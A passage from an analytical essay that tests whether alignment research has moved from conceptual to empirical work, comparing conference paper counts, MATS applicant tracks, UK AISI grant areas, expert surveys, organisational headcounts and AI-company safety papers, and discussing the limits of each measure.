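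Deleted posts are harder to recover. The 2024 entry on QACI, a plan to give an AI system a fully mathematical goal, once linked to a critique. A reader reported that the link was dead, said the author seemed to have deleted the post, and suggested removing the link. The entry now reads "none found" under critiques, so someone trying to work out why QACI had no entry in 2025 wouldn't know the critique had existed unless they also read the comments.

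## Do measures made by other means show the same shift?

Conference proceedings, staff lists and admissions figures don't depend on who posts to a forum or which agendas a reviewer has heard of, so they can be used to check the catalogs. The recent ones consistently show that conceptual work is now a small minority of alignment research. They are less useful for tracing how it became one, because most cover a short period and sort research by topic instead of method.

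### Papers at conferences

In the newest count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences (four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics). They examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. To do this, they sorted six years of safety papers by one rule, which nobody has done for the Shallow Reviews.

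A language model read each title and abstract and selected the papers mainly about safety or ethics. A related model with longer instructions then checked how central safety or ethics was to each paper and assigned each safety paper one main topic out of 19. When a model from a different family repeated this second step on a sample, it assigned the same broad group of topics 85% of the time.

The paper counts in brackets follow from the published percentages:

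| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |

The share of safety papers on agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell almost to zero because the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold. Researchers still published agent foundations papers at a slow, fairly steady rate. The count rose from six to eight, with roughly six a year in the four years between, for a total of 37.

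Silva and Oduro mark the 2020 shares as unstable because there were so few papers. If the model mislabelled two of that year's six agent foundations papers, their true share was 12%. If it mislabelled five, the share was 3%, still well above the 2025 figure. It is therefore fairly certain that the share fell, but uncertain by how much. The conferences nearly tripled in size, and agent foundations did not keep pace, which would have taken about 17 papers in 2025.

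More than half of the change was from one kind of empirical work to another, rather than away from theory. Interpretability and monitoring lost 23 percentage points and agent foundations lost 17, while research on attacking, constraining and testing models gained 42.

Agent foundations is also a poor stand-in for conceptual work, because a conceptual essay on supervising advanced AI would be classed under scalable oversight. Silva and Oduro's second model recorded whether a paper used formal theory, conceptual analysis, a proof or argument alone. They don't report those figures but plan to release the data, which would let anyone count conceptual papers directly.

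For now, another of their figures gives a rough upper limit on the share of conceptual work. Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, appear in 93.8% of the safety papers, which leaves about 135 papers without any. If conceptual work means work with no experiments, its share can hardly exceed about 6%. The share could be higher if a theorem with a small experiment, like the one by Richens and colleagues, counts as conceptual.

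The count also depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow one, modelled on the risks that AI companies cover in their safety policies, and put learning theory and the reliability of ordinary models in other classes. A paper proving a theorem about agents could easily fall outside the count if its abstract doesn't mention safety. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of which safety and ethics researchers write papers together, used a broader definition. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers it classed as safety, and their model put only 27% of them in that class.

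A broader definition would probably add many 2020 papers on robustness. Agent foundations would then start from a lower share and fall by fewer percentage points, even though researchers had written the same papers.

AI research as a whole moved in the same direction. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses a language model to sort papers from five leading AI conferences by method. Theoretical papers made up 10% in 2014, peaked at 15% in 2015 and fell to 6% in 2024. Their share fell because empirical work grew rapidly, while the number of theoretical papers did not fall. The classification roughly matches how researchers describe their own work at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2019, authors described 9% of submitted papers as mainly theoretical, and the model put 10.3% of accepted papers in that class.

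An alignment researcher who starts publishing at these conferences therefore joins a literature that is 94% empirical. Some of the shift in alignment may have happened because people trained in ordinary machine learning joined the field and kept using their usual methods. That could happen without anyone deciding that theory had failed.

Reviews of different subjects find different mixes of work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) narrowed 172 papers on value alignment to 85 and sorted them by type. It found largely specific techniques and proposals for how to think about the problem, so conceptual work is still prominent there. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a broader review, includes many papers on safe reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error while avoiding dangerous mistakes. Neither review measures how the balance between methods changed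 over time.

### A training programme, a funding call and two surveys

MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 research mentors in each round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for summer 2026, when applicants could tick one or more of five tracks. Of the 2,203 applicants, 76% ticked "Empirical" and 31% ticked "Theory". Of the 126 who received offers, 107 (85%) had ticked "Empirical" and 36 (29%) had ticked "Theory".

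At least 17 of the people with offers must have ticked both boxes. At most 19, or 15%, had not ticked "Empirical", and some of those may have wanted to work on policy. So 29% were open to theory, but few if any wanted to do only theory. Ticking a box takes little effort, so the 29% measures interest and is probably far above the share of fellows who went on to write theoretical papers.

These figures cover one round. An earlier report, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, gives the share of fellows' presentations that featured interpretability (52%), but this share can't be compared with the later track figures because it measures a topic. The tracks also change. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven for winter 2027, including biosecurity and field-building. A series of track counts would therefore partly reflect changes in how the programme was organised.

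A large funding call from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave much more space to theory. AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders the subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a grant listing, puts information theory and cryptography first, followed by computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Interpretability and benchmarks appear much later.

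In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the safety community underrated, so these subjects are not a representative sample of the field. Its choice of areas is weak evidence that theory was scarce, since some of them were empirical.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and a total fund of £27 million. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received funding for a project on incentives and information for controlling AI systems. Another project will test a more predictable training algorithm at scale. AISI doesn't count the 60 projects by method, but others could do so from the full list it published. There may be no later round to compare them with, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

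Surveys measure what researchers want more of. *Expert Survey* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked experts to rate research areas from one to five for importance and for tractability, and multiplied the two averages. Practical testing and monitoring scored higher than theory, and six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved improving tests for dangerous abilities. Tests of hacking ability, for instance, scored 4.50 × 4.25, or about 19 out of 25.

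This scoring puts theory at a disadvantage if experts consider it important but hard. An area with ratings of 5 and 3 scores 15, while one with two ratings of 4 scores 16. Some of the scores also appear to rest on only four ratings, so the exact order means little.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not think current agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. This is compatible with the IAPS result, since a researcher can rank evaluations first and still want more variety. But AE Studio has an unusual agenda itself, so it has some interest in the finding. Neither survey shows what work researchers were doing.

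### Headcounts by organisation

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the staff of 70 organisations that do technical safety research. The 67 still active had, by his estimate, 604 full-time-equivalent staff in total. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

Each organisation is listed under one category. Three active groups with a combined eight FTEs are under agent foundations, and the Alignment Research Center, with four FTEs, is under theoretical research. Together they make up 2% of the active staff. Adding every group listed under provably safe AI, multi-agent alignment or interdisciplinary work, and the independent researchers Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, brings the total to 36 FTEs, or 6%.

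A table like this does not show theorists who work inside larger organisations. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability, and Google DeepMind's 30 are under miscellaneous research, although the 2025 Shallow Review lists a DeepMind team that works on causal models of agents. But commenters thought the figures for both companies were too low, and adding more of their staff would reduce the theory share. Including the 500 or more people whom the Shallow Review counted under iterative alignment would also reduce it.

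The table also gives founding dates, which allow a rough estimate for earlier years. The organisations that existed in 2015 have 56 FTEs, ten of them at MIRI, so agent foundations would have had 18% of the staff. In 2025 its share was 1.3%, or 2% with the Alignment Research Center. The number of people hardly changed, from ten to eight, or 12 with the center included.

But this calculation assumes that every organisation was always as large as it is now, or as it was when it closed. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. A commenter who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were working on the problem then, and McAleese agreed that the estimate for that year was too high. If there were 30 and MIRI did have ten of them, a third of the staff worked on agent foundations. The share has therefore probably fallen by more than the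 table shows.

McAleese's earlier count doesn't show when the fall happened. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from 2022, put the number of technical researchers at about 300, but it counted conceptual work as technical research. It also relied partly on the forums. McAleese estimated that about 80 people worked outside the listed organisations by going through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months.

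The headcounts are less independent of the catalogs than they look, so agreement among these records may come from shared information. McAleese was one of the reviewers for the 2024 Shallow Review, and the 2025 headcount used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year is very close to the "around 20%" in the 2025 Shallow Review, which may reflect a shared source. At least 14 of the young organisations in *A genealogy of AI safety* are also in McAleese's table, including several with five people or fewer.

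### Papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 topics.

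Improving human feedback accounts for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness for 10, and safety evaluations for 9. The topic closest to conceptual work, "safety by design", includes formal proofs about how a system will behave and has 2 papers (3%). Some of the other papers could be conceptual, since the human feedback topic includes proposals for debate between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues didn't record methods, so their data can't show how many are.

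The count leaves out anything the companies published only as a blog post, which probably removes both short arguments and small experiments. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version because their code had missed relevant papers. Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the result on LessWrong in *IAPS*, where Arthur Conmy commented that the data looked fairly noisy in the area Conmy knew.

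A single total for 31 months cannot show a trend. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* follows companies over time and finds that their work on alignment and on testing accelerated, but it also sorts papers only by topic. Both studies measure organisations that train large models and have obvious reasons to experiment on them, so a small share of conceptual work there is weak evidence about universities or independent researchers.

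### The measures side by side

| Measure | Unit | Period | Conceptual share or nearest substitute | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Safety papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Agent foundations: 18%, then 0.6% | Share down, number steady |
| *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* | All papers at five AI conferences | 2014–2024 | Theoretical papers: 10%, then 6% | Share down, number not down |
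| MATS | People offered places | Summer 2026 | Ticked "Theory": 29%, with overlap | One round only |
| McAleese | FTEs at safety organisations | 2025 | Agent foundations and theory: 2% | Share down since 2015 on a rough estimate |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies | 2022–2024 | Safety by design: 3% | One total only |

The theory shares differ partly because the categories differ. Agent foundations is one branch of theory, while "Theory" on an application form can mean anything from mathematics to philosophy. Interpretability has a more settled meaning, and its share varies less. It accounts for about 20% of McAleese's active FTEs, 24% of the company papers and, if monitoring is included, a third of the 2025 conference papers. The comparable section of the 2025 Shallow Review has 26% of the outputs. Since these records seem to describe roughly the same field, differing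 definitions probably explain much of the difference in their theory shares.

Differences in coverage also help to explain why the 2025 Shallow Review's theory share of 8% is higher than most of the figures in the table. Silva and Oduro found two conference papers on control in six years, whereas the Shallow Review listed 22 outputs on it in one year, about ten of them conceptual. Much of the research on control never reaches a main conference track, so conference counts miss some conceptual work that the catalogs include.

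The conference papers are the most useful check because Silva and Oduro took them from official proceedings, not from a list of agendas or forum posts. However, they drew their 19 topics partly from the *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists among related efforts to map the field. The topics therefore reflect the same recent discussions as the agenda catalogs, and Silva and Oduro applied them to papers written up to five years earlier.

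The larger problem is the period these measures cover. Ngo places the start of the empirical turn around 2015, and Shimi thought experimental work was already dominant by 2021. Silva and Oduro's series begins in 2020, when only six of their 34 safety papers were on agent foundations. The measures that go back further are McAleese's founding dates, which come with doubtful staff numbers, and a study of AI research in general. If most of the shift happened between 2015 and 2020, none of these measures shows it directly.
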